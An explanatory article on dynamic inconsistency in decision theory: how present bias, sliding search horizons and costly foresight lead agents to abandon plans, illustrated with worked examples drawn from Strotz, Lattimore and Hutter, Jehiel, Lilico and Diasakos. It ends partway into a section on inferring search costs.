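# Dynamic inconsistency in agents with limited planning capacity

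## Plans, consistency over time and limited foresight

Dynamic inconsistency is a mismatch between what an agent plans to do and what it prefers to do when the time comes. For example, someone resolves in January to start saving in March, but in March spends the money, even though their income and expenses are exactly what they expected. Economists and philosophers have studied such reversals since the 1950s. They have mainly studied people, but they use "agent" for anything that chooses among actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Most of this work attributes the reversals to preferences that change over time. Reversals may also arise because an agent that cannot think a problem through to its end has to plan from a partial view of it, and that view changes as the agent moves forward.

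A decision tree lays such a problem out as a branching diagram. At some points the agent chooses, at others a random draw settles what happens next, and every path ends in an outcome that the agent values. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, used one in an experiment that is small enough to hold in the head:

- First draw
  - 75%: the game ends with £0
  - 25%: the player reaches a choice
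    - Safe: £8 for certain
    - Risky: a second draw
      - 80%: £14
      - 20%: £0

A plan specifies in advance what the agent will do at each decision point it may reach. This tree has one decision point and so two simple plans. "Safe if I get there" gives a 25% chance of £8, and "Risky if I get there" gives a 20% chance of £14 (a quarter of 80%). Neither plan binds the player, who can still choose differently after the first draw.

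Hey and Paradiso (1999) point out in *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* that authors differ on how much a plan has to cover. The economist Peter Hammond requires a plan to prescribe equivalent behaviour in any two decision trees that offer the same chances of the same outcomes. The philosopher Edward McClennen requires only a choice at each point that the agent can reach by carrying out the plan's earlier stages. On McClennen's definition, consistency is something the agent has to achieve and rationality does not guarantee it, so the agent may depart from its plan.

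A stated plan, which is what an agent says it will do, is different again. A player may announce that she will gamble even though she has worked out that she prefers the £8. An observer who could follow her reasoning would infer a different plan from the one she announced.

### Consistency, news and the past

An agent is dynamically consistent if, when it reaches a later decision point as foreseen, it still prefers the action it had planned. The player who plans Risky and wins the first draw is consistent if she still wants Risky, but not if she now wants the £8.

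A change of mind counts as a reversal only if the choice arrives "as foreseen", meaning that nothing has happened that the plan didn't allow for. Suppose that after the first draw the organiser announces that Risky will pay out only half the time. Its average payout falls from £11.20 to £7, and a player who switches to Safe has not been inconsistent, because she faces a different choice from the one she planned for. Winning the first draw is also information, but her plan already allowed for it ("*if* I get there").

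Separability requires that a choice depend only on what can still happen, not on past events or on branches the agent can no longer reach. Cubitt and colleagues make this precise by taking the part of the tree that begins at the choice between Safe and Risky and offering it to the agent on its own. Separability holds if the agent picks the same option there as she would after winning the draw. Someone who would gamble if offered the choice on its own, but who takes the £8 after a win because she feels she should not push her luck, violates separability.

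Separability and dynamic consistency are easily confused, but a well-known pattern of preferences, which economists call the common ratio effect, distinguishes them. Experimenters have repeatedly found people who prefer £8 for certain to an 80% chance of £14, yet prefer a 20% chance of £14 to a 25% chance of £8. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Expected utility theory, the standard account on which an agent weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, rules out this combination.

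At the start of the tree, a person with these preferences compares a 20% chance of £14 with a 25% chance of £8 and plans to choose Risky. If she wins the draw and then considers only what can still happen, she chooses between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14, and takes the £8. This respects separability but breaks her plan. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that she would instead keep weighing each option by its chances in the whole tree, including the 75% branch that is now closed. She would then gamble as planned, which is dynamically consistent but violates separability. Cubitt and colleagues note that anyone whose preferences depart from expected utility theory must violate at least one of a small set of such principles.

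### Planning ahead and committing ahead

Another of those principles is timing independence, which means that the agent makes the same choice whether it must commit before an uncertain event or can wait until afterwards. Testing this requires a second version of the game, in which the player commits to Safe or Risky before the first draw. Hey and Paradiso call this version the planned problem and the original the sequential problem. They consider the two strategically equivalent because both offer the same set of probability distributions over final outcomes.

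The player with common-ratio preferences who looks only forward would commit to Risky in the planned problem but take Safe in the sequential one. She therefore violates both timing independence and dynamic consistency. These are different properties, though cases like hers make them easy to confuse. Dynamic consistency compares a non-binding plan with the action that follows it in the same game, while timing independence compares a binding early choice in one game with a free later choice in another.

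An agent can satisfy dynamic consistency without timing independence, or the reverse. Suppose a player knows that she will want the £8 once she has won the draw. She plans to take Safe and then does, so she is dynamically consistent. But if she could commit before the draw, she would choose Risky, which violates timing independence. Suppose another player casually expects to gamble but takes the £8 when the moment comes. If she had to commit in advance, she would think harder and choose the £8 then too. Her binding and free choices match, although she dropped her plan. An experiment that compares only binding choices with free ones therefore cannot show that anyone abandoned a plan. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, were careful about this distinction. They tested four principles of dynamic choice and found a violation of timing independence.

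### Strotz and the moving present

The formal study of these reversals begins with Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). Strotz asked whether a person who is free to reconsider will stick to the plan that looked best at the start, if everything they expected about their future desires and means turns out to be true. In the standard model of choice over time, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937, each person has a single utility function for life and discounts the future by a constant factor per period. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, credits Strotz with the first formal treatment of a utility function that changes.

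His consumer has a fixed stock of goods to use up between date 0 and date T, and faces no risk. At any present date τ she ranks the possible consumption paths C(t) by

Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt, taken from 0 to T.

Here u is her utility at moment t, and λ is her discount function, the weight she puts on a moment according to its distance from the present. The best plan equalises the discounted marginal utility of consumption, which is λ times the extra utility from consuming a little more, across all remaining moments. Otherwise, she could gain by shifting some consumption from one moment to another.

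As time passes, τ grows and every future date gets closer, so its weight may change. The plan survives if the relative weights of future dates stay the same. If the relative weight of two dates changes, the old plan no longer satisfies the equality that made it optimal, and a different plan looks better. For the original plan to survive at every later date, the ratio of λ(t₁ − τ) to λ(t₂ − τ) must therefore not depend on τ. Strotz proved that this happens only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which means that the consumer discounts at a constant rate. Economists call this exponential discounting. In Strotz's example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1956 as it is in 1957.

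He specified that the problem arises when a person gives a day extra weight because it is near, since that weight shifts to later days as time passes. If she looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, the extra weight stays with that date as it approaches.

A consumer who has no constant discount rate and reconsiders from time to time follows each plan only until the next review, so she completes only the last one. She is replanning, which means searching again at a later step and acting on the new result instead of the old plan. An agent can replan and still be consistent. In Strotz's model, an exponential discounter can replan every morning and will arrive at the same plan every time.

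The word "myopia" in Strotz's title can mislead, because his consumer sees every date up to T and knows exactly what each path would give her. She is unusual in the weight she gives each date.

### Present bias in numbers

This peculiarity usually takes the form of present bias, in which the agent's preferences themselves give extra weight to the immediate moment. For example, suppose a person can have £60 on day 10 or £100 on day 12, and she values a reward at its amount divided by one plus the number of days she must wait. This is a simple case of hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first days of delay and more gently after that.

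| Judged on | £60 on day 10 | £100 on day 12 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 60/11 = 5.5 | 100/13 = 7.7 | £100 |
| Day 8 | 60/3 = 20 | 100/5 = 20 | neither |
| Day 10 | 60/1 = 60 | 100/3 = 33.3 | £60 |

On day 0 she plans to wait for the £100 rather than take the £60. She is indifferent between them on day 8, prefers the £60 after that, and takes it on day 10. Neither reward has changed, and she has no new information.

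Suppose someone facing the same choice discounts exponentially, multiplying a reward's value by 0.8 for each day of delay. On day 0 the £60 is worth 6.4 to her and the £100 is worth 6.9. On day 10 they are worth 60 and 64. She prefers the £100 on both days because the ratio of its value to that of the £60 is always (100/60) × 0.8², which doesn't depend on the current date. A more impatient exponential discounter, with a factor of 0.7, prefers the £60 on both days. So a person can be very impatient and still be consistent. The reversal requires a discount rate that depends on how close the rewards are.

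The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the same pattern as two discount curves that cross, and cites experiments suggesting that it is common in humans and other animals. Its everyday example is a person who always means to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save comes near, prefers one more small indulgence first.

A naive agent ignores her future preference reversals. She plans on day 0 to wait for the £100, but takes the £60 on day 10. A sophisticated agent foresees her reversals and either chooses the best plan that she will actually carry out or restricts her later choices in advance. Strotz did the latter when he took his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, giving up the interest he could have earned. A resolute agent, a type that McClennen defended, carries out her original plan despite the reversal.

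### When the foresight is short

All of these agents can see the whole decision tree, but real agents often can't or don't bother to. *Thinking Ahead* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, 2005) bases its model on the observation that people generally do not think through a complete plan of action, because deliberating takes time.

Search depth, or foresight, is the number of steps of the decision tree that an agent examines before acting. At the start of the £14 game, a player with a depth of one sees that she will either get nothing or face some choice. With a depth of two, she also sees the £8 and that Risky leads to another draw. She needs a depth of three to see what that draw pays. Her leaf evaluation is her estimate of the value of whatever lies beyond her depth (the "leaves" are the points where her search stops). Even if two players with a depth of two have identical tastes for money and risk,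 a pessimistic one might value the second draw at £0 and plan Safe, while an optimistic one might value it at £12 and plan Risky.

Diasakos (2009), in *Complexity and Bounded Rationality in Individual Decision Problems*, formalises this idea. His agent's horizon at depth t includes every chain of decision and chance points up to t steps long. Inside the horizon, the agent perceives every payoff correctly and optimises without error. Beyond it, she knows only the worst payoff each course of action could lead to, and she expects at least that much. In one of his decision trees, an agent who looks one step ahead sees one branch worth 5 and another worth 1. A third branch is worth 11.25 to an agent who can see all four steps to the end. If the short-sighted agent expects less than 5 from the third branch, she chooses the one worth 5.

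That is a poor choice, but it is not yet an inconsistency, since she has not dropped a plan. An inconsistency can arise one step later. If she searches the same number of steps ahead each time she acts (a sliding horizon), she begins to see payoffs that she had only estimated. If thinking one step further also reduces her utility (a search cost), she may look further ahead at some points than at others. In either case, she may find that her plan no longer looks best, even though the odds and prizes have not changed and she has received no outside information. Diasakos argues that costly search can explain both violations of timing independence and dynamic inconsistency, without any change in how the agent values the final outcomes.

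This short-sighted agent and the present-biased one may look the same to an observer, because both make a plan and then do something else. The present-biased agent sees both rewards clearly but weighs them differently on day 10 than on day 0, while the short-sighted agent keeps the same weights but sees a different part of the tree. Strotz's theorem covers only the present-biased agent, because his consumer never has to estimate what comes later. It leaves open whether an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can abandon a plan only because its foresight is short.

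## How a moving search horizon overturns a plan

An agent whose preferences never change can still abandon a plan because its foresight is short. Suppose an agent playing a game counts only the rewards from the current step and the next. Nothing happens at step 0. At step 1, the agent can take 5 and finish, or take 0 and receive 8 at step 2.

| When the agent searches | Steps in view | Take the 5 | Wait | Choice for step 1 |
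|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0 and 1 | 5 | 0 | take the 5 |
| Step 1 | 1 and 2 | 5 | 0 + 8 = 8 | wait |

At step 0 the 8 is beyond the agent's search horizon, so the agent plans to take the 5. By step 1 the horizon has moved forward to include the 8, so the agent waits instead, although neither the game nor its preferences have changed.

With different payoffs, the agent can plan to go on and then finish instead, the reverse of what it did in the first game. Suppose that at step 1 it can either finish with nothing or take 3 and then lose 10 at step 2. From step 0 it sees the 3 but not the loss, so it plans to take the 3. At step 1 it also sees the loss, calculates that going on would yield 3 − 10 = −7, and finishes.

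In both games, though, the agent ends up refusing the larger immediate reward. This is the only kind of reversal possible with a two-step horizon and no estimate of the rewards beyond it, because the agent's plan for step 1 considers only the reward at step 1. With a three-step horizon, the agent can also plan to wait and then take the immediate reward. For example, suppose the agent must choose at step 1 between an immediate 5 and a path that gives 0 at step 1, 8 at step 2 and an unavoidable loss of 10 at step 3. At step 0 it sees the 8 but not the loss, so it plans to wait. At step 1 it also sees the loss, values waiting at −2, and takes the 5. To an observer, this looks just like the person who resolved to wait for £100 and then took the £60.

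### The depth behind the plan

A search of depth k that starts at step 0 has k − j steps left when it reaches a decision point j steps ahead. The agent's plan for that point is therefore the choice that a searcher of depth k − j would make there. When the agent arrives, however, it searches to the full depth k. For example, a program that searches ten steps deep plans its action four steps ahead by looking six steps beyond that point, but when it gets there, it looks ten steps beyond it before choosing.

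To write this down, let V(0, s) be the leaf evaluation of a position s, r(s, a) the reward for taking action a there, and γ the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. Each deeper search builds on a shallower one:

Q(d, s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(d − 1, s′)]

V(d, s) = the largest Q(d, s, a) over the available actions

Here s′ is the next position and E averages over chance. At a position s that is j steps ahead, the planned action is the one with the largest Q(k − j, s, a), and the action the agent later chooses there is the one with the largest Q(k, s, a). Ties aside, the agent reverses exactly when these two actions differ at some position the plan reaches, and it departs from the plan at the first such position.

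In the opening example, k is 2, j is 1 and the leaf evaluation is 0 everywhere. A searcher of depth 1 takes the 5, while a searcher of depth 2 waits for the 8. If the later reward were 4, both would take the 5 and the plan would not change. So a sliding horizon can reverse a plan, but does not always do so.

An exact leaf evaluation removes these reversals. Let W(s) be the true value of position s, meaning what the agent could expect from it by choosing perfectly to the end. W(s) is the largest, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted true value of what follows. So if V(0, s) = W(s) at every position, a search of depth 1 also returns W(s), and so does every deeper search. Every depth then ranks the actions in the same way, so it no longer matters that the agent looks fewer steps past a position when planning for it than when choosing there. In the example,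 an agent that knew at step 0 that waiting leads to a position worth 8 would plan to wait.

An inexact evaluation can still be accurate enough to prevent a reversal. If its error is at most e at any position, a search of depth d values every action to within γᵈe of the truth, because each step of search shrinks the effect of the error by the factor γ, and averaging over chance and picking the best action cannot enlarge it. The plan for step j comes from a search of depth k − j, which is accurate to within γᵏ⁻ʲe, and the bound on the later search is at least as tight. The action gap at a point is the difference in true value between the best and second-best actions. In the worst case, a search underrates the best action and overrates its rival by γᵏ⁻ʲe each, so if the action gap exceeds 2γᵏ⁻ʲe, both searches pick the best action and no reversal can occur there.

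In the 5-or-8 game, with no discounting, the gap is 3. An agent that values the position after waiting at 7 has an error of 1, and its plan is safe because 3 is more than 2 × 1. An agent that values it at 6 has an error of 2. Since 3 is less than 2 × 2, the bound doesn't guarantee that this agent will keep its plan, but it still plans to wait and does. The reversal occurs only if the estimate is below 5, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

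The guarantee is weakest at the end of a plan. With γ = 0.9, a depth of 10 and a maximum error of 5, an action gap above 3.9 protects the next step, but the last step needs a gap above 9.

A similar argument bounds the agent's loss from acting on a limited search. Each choice falls short of the best action by at most 2γᵏe, so the total loss over infinitely many discounted steps is at most 2γᵏe/(1 − γ). For the same γ and e, this bound is about 35 at a depth of 10 and about 4 at a depth of 30. It doesn't limit the number of reversals, because an agent can switch between two almost equally good actions and lose almost nothing.

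### Weights that slide and weights tied to dates

Strotz considered weights that depend only on how far away a date is. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the weights change with the agent's age as well. At each time k their agent has a list of weights, with d(k, t) for a reward that arrives at time t. They proved that the agent keeps its plans in every possible environment if and only if these lists are proportional over the dates still to come. For each k there must be a constant α(k) such that

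d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

If the agent's weights at time k are proportional to its weights at time 1, it ranks plans the same way at both times, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. Proportionality is also necessary. If the ratio of the weights on two dates changes between time 1 and time k, then two rewards on those dates that leave the agent indifferent at time 1 will not leave it indifferent at time k. A slight change to one of the rewards then produces a preference at time 1 that reverses by time k. If the weights must also depend only on how far away each date is, they have to shrink by a constant factor per step, which is Strotz's result.

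An agent that adds up rewards within a sliding horizon fails this test, and an agent with a fixed end date passes it. These are their weights in the 5-or-8 game:

| Agent | Weight on step 1 | Weight on step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding horizon, at step 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sliding horizon, at step 1 | 1 | 1 |
| End date after step 1, at step 0 | 1 | 0 |
| End date after step 1, at step 1 | 1 | 0 |

No constant α turns the sliding agent's first list into its second. The agent with an end date has two identical lists, so its α is 1. Its search depth shrinks by one with each step, so when it reaches a point j steps ahead, it has the depth k − j on which it based its plan.

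An agent can be consistent in this way and still choose badly. The agent with the end date takes the 5 as planned and never gets the 8. Lattimore and Hutter add that whoever sets the end date must know the agent's lifetime beforehand.

They also describe the sliding horizon as a preference, with the agent giving no weight to rewards beyond the horizon. A short-sighted agent may care about those rewards but fail to see them. The two agents make the same choices as long as the short-sighted one values every leaf at 0. Their choices can differ once its leaf evaluation is informative, because the evaluation then estimates the rewards beyond the horizon. A searcher that discounts at a constant rate and has an accurate evaluation can therefore keep its plans as its horizon moves forward, which is consistent with the theorem.

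An agent that ignores everything beyond its search horizon can end up with no reward at all. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's environments, an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward, which grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. It receives nothing while it waits. An agent with a two-step horizon waits at the first step because it plans to collect the 2/3 at the second. At the second step it sees the 3/4 and waits again. At every later step it again abandons its plan to stop, so it never collects a reward. An agent that discounts by a constant factor of 0.9 stops at the third step. Lattimore and Hutter remark that many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth but rarely seem to get into serious trouble of this sort, presumably because few games have such a reward structure.

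An agent that anticipated its own reversals could do better. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player who predicts what the later ones will do. In the growing-reward environment, this gives two equilibria. The agent stops at any odd-numbered step in one and at any even-numbered step in the other. In the second, it waits at step 1 because it correctly expects to stop at step 2, and it gets the 2/3. It is unclear in general how the players would settle on one equilibrium, and Lattimore and Hutter count this as another reason to prefer consistent weights.

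Long horizons cause much less trouble. Lattimore and Hutter also proved a bound on how much the agent loses through its later reversals, as judged by its initial weights. The bound depends on how much the lists of weights differ from one step to the next. For constant-rate discounting cut off after H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a weight of 1 on the first step, the bound is 2γᴴ(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9 and the horizon is 10 steps, the loss could be as large as 4.5, while the most the agent could collect within its horizon is 6.5. With a horizon of 50 steps, the loss is at most 0.1, compared with a maximum of 9.9.

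Some theorists design artificial agents that avoid the problem. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a single sequence of weights tied to dates and rescales the weights at each step, which preserves their proportions. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) give their agent a fixed lifetime. They attribute time inconsistency to bad planning, because the agent wrongly predicts its own actions.

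### Agents that forecast their own behaviour

A short-sighted agent might instead anticipate its own actions correctly. The economist Philippe Jehiel modeled this possibility in *Limited horizon forecast in repeated alternate games* (1995), where two players take turns without end. Each forecasts a limited number of coming moves, including their own, and picks the action with the highest average payoff over those moves, ignoring later payoffs. In equilibrium the forecasts are correct, and Jehiel proved that such an equilibrium always exists when each player has finitely many actions.

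Jehiel's player predicts their later moves and does not try to settle them now. Lilico (2003), in *Limited Foresight*, a doctoral thesis on the subject, contrasts this player with a naive planner, who chooses a whole plan over the horizon and expects to follow it. One of Lilico's examples is a game for a single player:

- Down: 1, and the game ends
- Up: 0, and a second choice
  - Down: 0, and the game ends
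  - Up: 2, followed by an unavoidable loss of 3

The player sees the payoffs of the current choice and the next one. A naive planner intends to go up twice to get the 2. At the second choice she sees the loss of 3, goes down instead, and ends with 0. Jehiel's player has learned from experience that if she went up she would then go down, though she isn't sure why. She compares the 1 from going down now with the 0 from going up first, and goes down at once. She doesn't reverse her plan, because her forecast matches what she would do.

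A similar game in Jehiel (2003), *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning*, gives the opposite result. It begins the same way, but going up and then down leads to a third choice, between 2 and −1. Going up twice pays 2 and then leads to a choice between −½ and −1. Jehiel assumes that the player weights all actions beyond her horizon equally. The player correctly forecasts that she would go up and then down, values what follows at ½ (the average of 2 and −1), and takes the 1 at the start. A naive planner would go up for the 2 she can see, change her mind at the second choice and go down instead, and collect the 2 at the third choice.

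| Total payoff | Full foresight | Naive planner | Player who forecasts herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lilico's game | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Jehiel's game | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A player who accurately predicts her own later moves will not reverse her plan, but she can end up worse off because she doesn't know what those moves will gain her.

Jehiel (1998), in *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria*, explains where such self-knowledge could come from. Each player starts with several possible forecasting rules, including some whose predictions in one period contradict those in the next. Players compare the rules with the moves they observe, and rules that fit badly come to seem less plausible. Occasional mistakes lead players to try moves they would otherwise avoid. Jehiel proved that as mistakes become rarer, play almost surely ends up in a limited forecast equilibrium. The argument needs many repetitions,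 so it suits recurring decisions better than a choice someone makes only once. Lilico also finds it odd that players remember perfectly what they did in such situations but not what payoffs followed.

In Jehiel's later version of the model, *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (2001), players do assign a value to what lies beyond the horizon, but that value depends on a randomly varying "state of mind". Their forecasts within the horizon are still correct. A player's choice can change because her valuation has changed, even if she sees nothing new as her horizon moves.

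The economist Ariel Rubinstein objected that Jehiel's players take their own future behaviour as given although they can influence it. Lilico answered by proving that the model is equivalent to one in which players plan over their whole horizon but consider only plans they will keep. This restriction can lower a player's payoff. Suppose that in each of two rounds a player can stop and take 2, or take 1 and go on. If she goes on twice, she receives a final 2. A player who sees two rounds at a time goes on in the first round, planning to stop in the second, but then goes on again and collects 4 in total. A player who considers only plans she will keep may stop immediately with 2.

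Lilico also applied Jehiel's model to a central bank that can raise employment for a while through surprise inflation. Bankers who always look two periods ahead produce less inflation than bankers with unlimited foresight, because they see only part of the lasting gain in employment. But they produce more than bankers who retire after two periods and do not care what happens next. A sliding horizon and a fixed end date can lead to different policies even when both are two periods long.

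### A horizon that grows

Jehiel and Lilico (2010), in *Smoking today and stopping tomorrow*, use limited foresight to interpret why people may smoke when they are young and stop when they are older. In the version in Lilico's thesis, a person decides in each period whether to smoke. She correctly foresees her own behaviour for a few periods, counting the present one, and forms no view of what comes after. She hardly discounts at all. Her payoff depends on what she does now and what she did in the last two periods:

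| Last two periods | Smoke now | Don't smoke now |
|---|---|---|
| Smoked in neither | 0 | 10 |
| Smoked in the earlier one only | 8 | 4 |
| Smoked in the later one only | 11 | 3 |
| Smoked in both | 9 | 0 |

With full foresight she would never smoke. With a horizon of two periods, a non-smoker who expects to smoke next period gets 0 + 11 = 11 from starting now and 10 + 0 = 10 from waiting, so she starts. A regular smoker who expects to continue gets 9 + 9 = 18 from smoking and 0 + 8 = 8 from skipping a period, so she continues. Smoking in every period is therefore an equilibrium. Never smoking is not an equilibrium, because someone who has just had her first cigarette gets 11 + 0 = 11 from smoking another and 3 + 4 = 7 from stopping, even if she expects not to smoke next period.

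With a horizon of three periods, a regular smoker who expects not to smoke from the next period onwards gets 0 + 4 + 10 = 14 if she stops now and 9 + 0 + 4 = 13 if she smokes once more. She stops because her horizon includes the third period, when settled abstinence gives her 10. Never smoking is now an equilibrium. Always smoking has stopped being one, because a non-smoker who expects to smoke later gets 21 if she puts off the first cigarette and 20 if she starts now.

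Her behaviour changes because her horizon grows from two periods to three, which she did not expect. Her tastes and her information about health do not change. While the horizon stays at two periods, it moves forward each period without causing her to reverse her plan, because she forecasts her smoking correctly. The mechanism therefore differs from the one in the 5-or-8 game, although both contrast a shallow search with a deeper one.

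Extending the horizon beyond three periods does not change whether either pattern is an equilibrium. Her payoffs depend on only two past periods, so if she behaves the same way from the next period onwards regardless of today's choice, that choice cannot affect payoffs after the third period. More generally, a planner can ignore payoffs beyond a short horizon when they are the same for every alternative.

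Jehiel and Lilico chose the payoffs themselves and defend them by appealing to everyday experience. Their model shows that longer foresight could explain why people quit, but it is not evidence that older people see further ahead.

### Limited foresight in a whole economy

Islah and Light (2025), in *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents*, return to a horizon of constant length. They model economies with very many households or firms, where interest rates or prices depend on what everyone does. Each household plans over an infinite future but forecasts the interest rate for only the next N periods, with a separate forecast for each sequence of booms and recessions. These forecasts must match how the economy evolves when households save as the model prescribes. After N periods, the household assumes rates stay constant and assigns a predetermined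 value to everything that follows.

Suppose a household looks one year ahead. It expects a rate of 4% if next year brings a boom, assumes the rate will stay at 4% after that, and plans how much to save in that case. The boom arrives and the rate is 4%, as forecast. The household now looks one year further, expects 2%, and saves a different amount. It had planned for the boom, but it has now replaced the assumed 4% for the following year with a forecast of 2%. Islah and Light attribute this inconsistency to the moving horizon and explicitly not to present bias.

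In this model, the household's view of the economy is cut off after N periods, but its view of its own future is not. Each time it plans, it does so as though it will not revise the plan, so it resembles Lilico's naive planner more than Jehiel's player. Islah and Light compare it to AlphaGo, a Go program that searches some way ahead and uses a trained network to value the positions beyond.

The bound on reversals derived above treats the largest evaluation error as fixed, so searching deeper can only help. That assumption can fail in an economy. In Islah and Light's simulations, forecast errors at first grew as households looked further ahead. Households that anticipate more fluctuations vary their saving more, which makes interest rates more variable and harder to predict. The errors must eventually shrink as the horizon approaches full foresight.

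## How much foresight an agent buys when thinking is costly

The same person thinks hard about buying a house and hardly at all about lunch, and a fixed search depth cannot explain the difference. Perhaps she could look further ahead in either case, but that takes effort, and she does it only when it seems worthwhile. Diasakos builds his model of limited foresight on this idea. His agent chooses her own search depth, so whether she makes a plan she will later drop depends on how much effort thinking takes and how much she stands to gain from it.

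The model applies to any decision tree that ends after finitely many steps. Each planning depth includes everything the agent can see at shorter depths. The agent first finds the best plan at each depth, given what she can see. She then picks the depth that leaves her best off after accounting for the effort of searching.

### What each depth shows

His tree with branches worth 5, 1 and 11.25, mentioned earlier, looks like this in full:

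- Upper: 5
- Lower: 1
- Middle: a fair coin toss, whose result the agent doesn't see, and then a choice
  - Down: 5, whatever the coin showed
  - Up
    - Heads: 10
    - Tails: a second fair coin toss
      - Heads: 5
      - Tails: a choice between 20 and 5

With full foresight, the agent chooses Middle, then Up, and takes the 20 if she gets the chance. Her expected payoff is ½ × 10 + ¼ × 5 + ¼ × 20 = 11.25.

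At depth 1, all she knows about Middle is that it begins with a coin toss and pays at least 5. The model represents her belief about the unseen part of a plan as a multiple, m, of the worst it could pay. If m is 1 she expects the worst, and if m is 2 she expects twice that. (This requires all payoffs to be positive.) So at depth t she values a plan at

(expected payoff from the endings she can see) + m(t) × (worst expected payoff from the rest).

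V(t) is the value of the best plan by this measure. In this tree, the best plan goes through Middle, except that Upper ties with Middle at depth 1 if she expects the worst.

| Depth | What comes into view | Value of Middle | If m = 1 | If m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first toss | 5m | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | Up or Down, and the 10 | 5 + 2.5m | 7.5 | 10 |
| 3 | second toss, and a 5 | 6.25 + 1.25m | 7.5 | 8.75 |
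| 4 | the choice between 20 and 5 | 11.25 | 11.25 | 11.25 |

Diasakos assumes that m never falls as the agent looks further ahead, which he interprets to mean that she does not become more pessimistic. He states in Proposition 1 that V(t) then never falls either. If search were free, she would look all the way to the end and choose as a fully rational agent would.

The last column of the table is a counterexample to the proposition. With m fixed at 2, the assumption holds, but the value drops from 10 to 8.75 between depths 2 and 3. At depth 2 she expects 10 if the first coin shows tails, but at depth 3 she finds that she would get only 5 in half of those cases. She is as optimistic as before about what she still can't see, so this discovery lowers the value. To keep V from falling, m would have to rise to at least 3. The proposition, as stated in the 2009 version of the paper, therefore needs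 a stronger assumption. The paper appears never to have been published in a journal. Versions circulated from 2008 to 2013, and the University of St Andrews lists Diasakos's 2013 version as a working paper.

The proposition does hold for an agent who always expects the worst, because looking further ahead can rule out bad outcomes but can't add new ones. Diasakos assumes such an agent in all his applications, and the same assumption applies in the examples below.

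A short-sighted agent who expects the worst can be better off after losing a bad option, even one she would never have used. Suppose we remove Down from the tree. This makes no difference to a fully rational agent, who would never choose Down after Middle. For an agent with a depth of 1, however, the worst outcome that can follow Middle rises from 5 to 7.5, so she now strictly prefers Middle to Upper, where before she was indifferent.

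### The price of looking further

The agent's search cost is C(t) = [1 − γ(t)]V(t), where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 giving the share of a plan's value that remains after subtracting the search cost. She chooses the depth t that maximizes V(t) − C(t), which equals γ(t)V(t). This γ is unrelated to the discount factor in the previous section.

Here are three agents who face the same tree but find thinking more or less costly:

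| Depth | V(t) | Low cost | Medium cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 | 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 | 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 | 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 | 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 0.6 × 11.25 = 6.75 | 0.5 × 11.25 = 5.6 | 0.4 × 11.25 = 4.5 |

The low-cost agent looks ahead to the end. The medium-cost agent does equally well at depths 2 and 3, and in the model she uses the smaller depth. The high-cost agent stops at depth 1.

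Looking one step further is worthwhile if γ(t + 1)V(t + 1) is larger than γ(t)V(t), or equivalently if

V(t + 1)/V(t) > γ(t)/γ(t + 1).

The left side is the proportional gain from the next step, and the right side is the proportional gain she needs to make that step worthwhile. For the medium-cost agent, going from depth 1 to depth 2 multiplies the value by 1.5, which is more than the 1.25 she needs. Going from depth 3 to depth 4 also multiplies it by 1.5, but she needs 1.6.

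An agent who applies this test one step at a time may stop too early. Suppose every extra step reduces the value that would otherwise remain by a sixth. Her net values at the four depths are then 5, 6.25, 5.2 and 6.5. She would stop at depth 2, because the third step gains her nothing, and miss the better result at depth 4. Diasakos's stopping rule therefore also requires net value to keep falling after the best depth. He also argues that a step that adds nothing brings no further reduction, which is why γ is the same at depths 2 and 3 in the table. This gets the agent past a completely useless step, but a step with a tiny gain could still stop her.

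### When a cheap plan gives way

The medium-cost agent chooses Middle and plans to go Up. Her plan must also cover the choice between 20 and 5, but she can't see those payoffs yet, so she has no reason to favour either option. If she happened to plan on the option that pays 5, she would change her mind when she arrived and saw both payoffs.

That reversal is weak, since she never preferred the 5. A smaller game produces a stronger reversal. Suppose an agent will soon choose between taking 5 and waiting, and that waiting leads to a further choice between 8 and 1. When she plans before the game begins, she sees only the first choice at depth 1 and both choices at depth 2. She expects the worst from what she can't see, so V(1) is 5 and V(2) is 8, a ratio of 1.6. If the second step must double the value to justify the extra thinking, she stops at depth 1 and plans to take the 5. When she reaches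 the first choice, even a one-step search reveals the 8, and she waits. She has dropped a plan that she strictly preferred when she made it, though her tastes and the game have not changed.

If the 8 becomes 12, the second step multiplies the value by 2.4, so she looks further before the game begins, plans to wait, and keeps her plan. An agent with a fixed depth of 1 would reverse her plan in both games. Raising a hidden reward should therefore eventually stop the reversals if people choose their depth, but not if their depth is fixed.

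### Reading the cost from the choice

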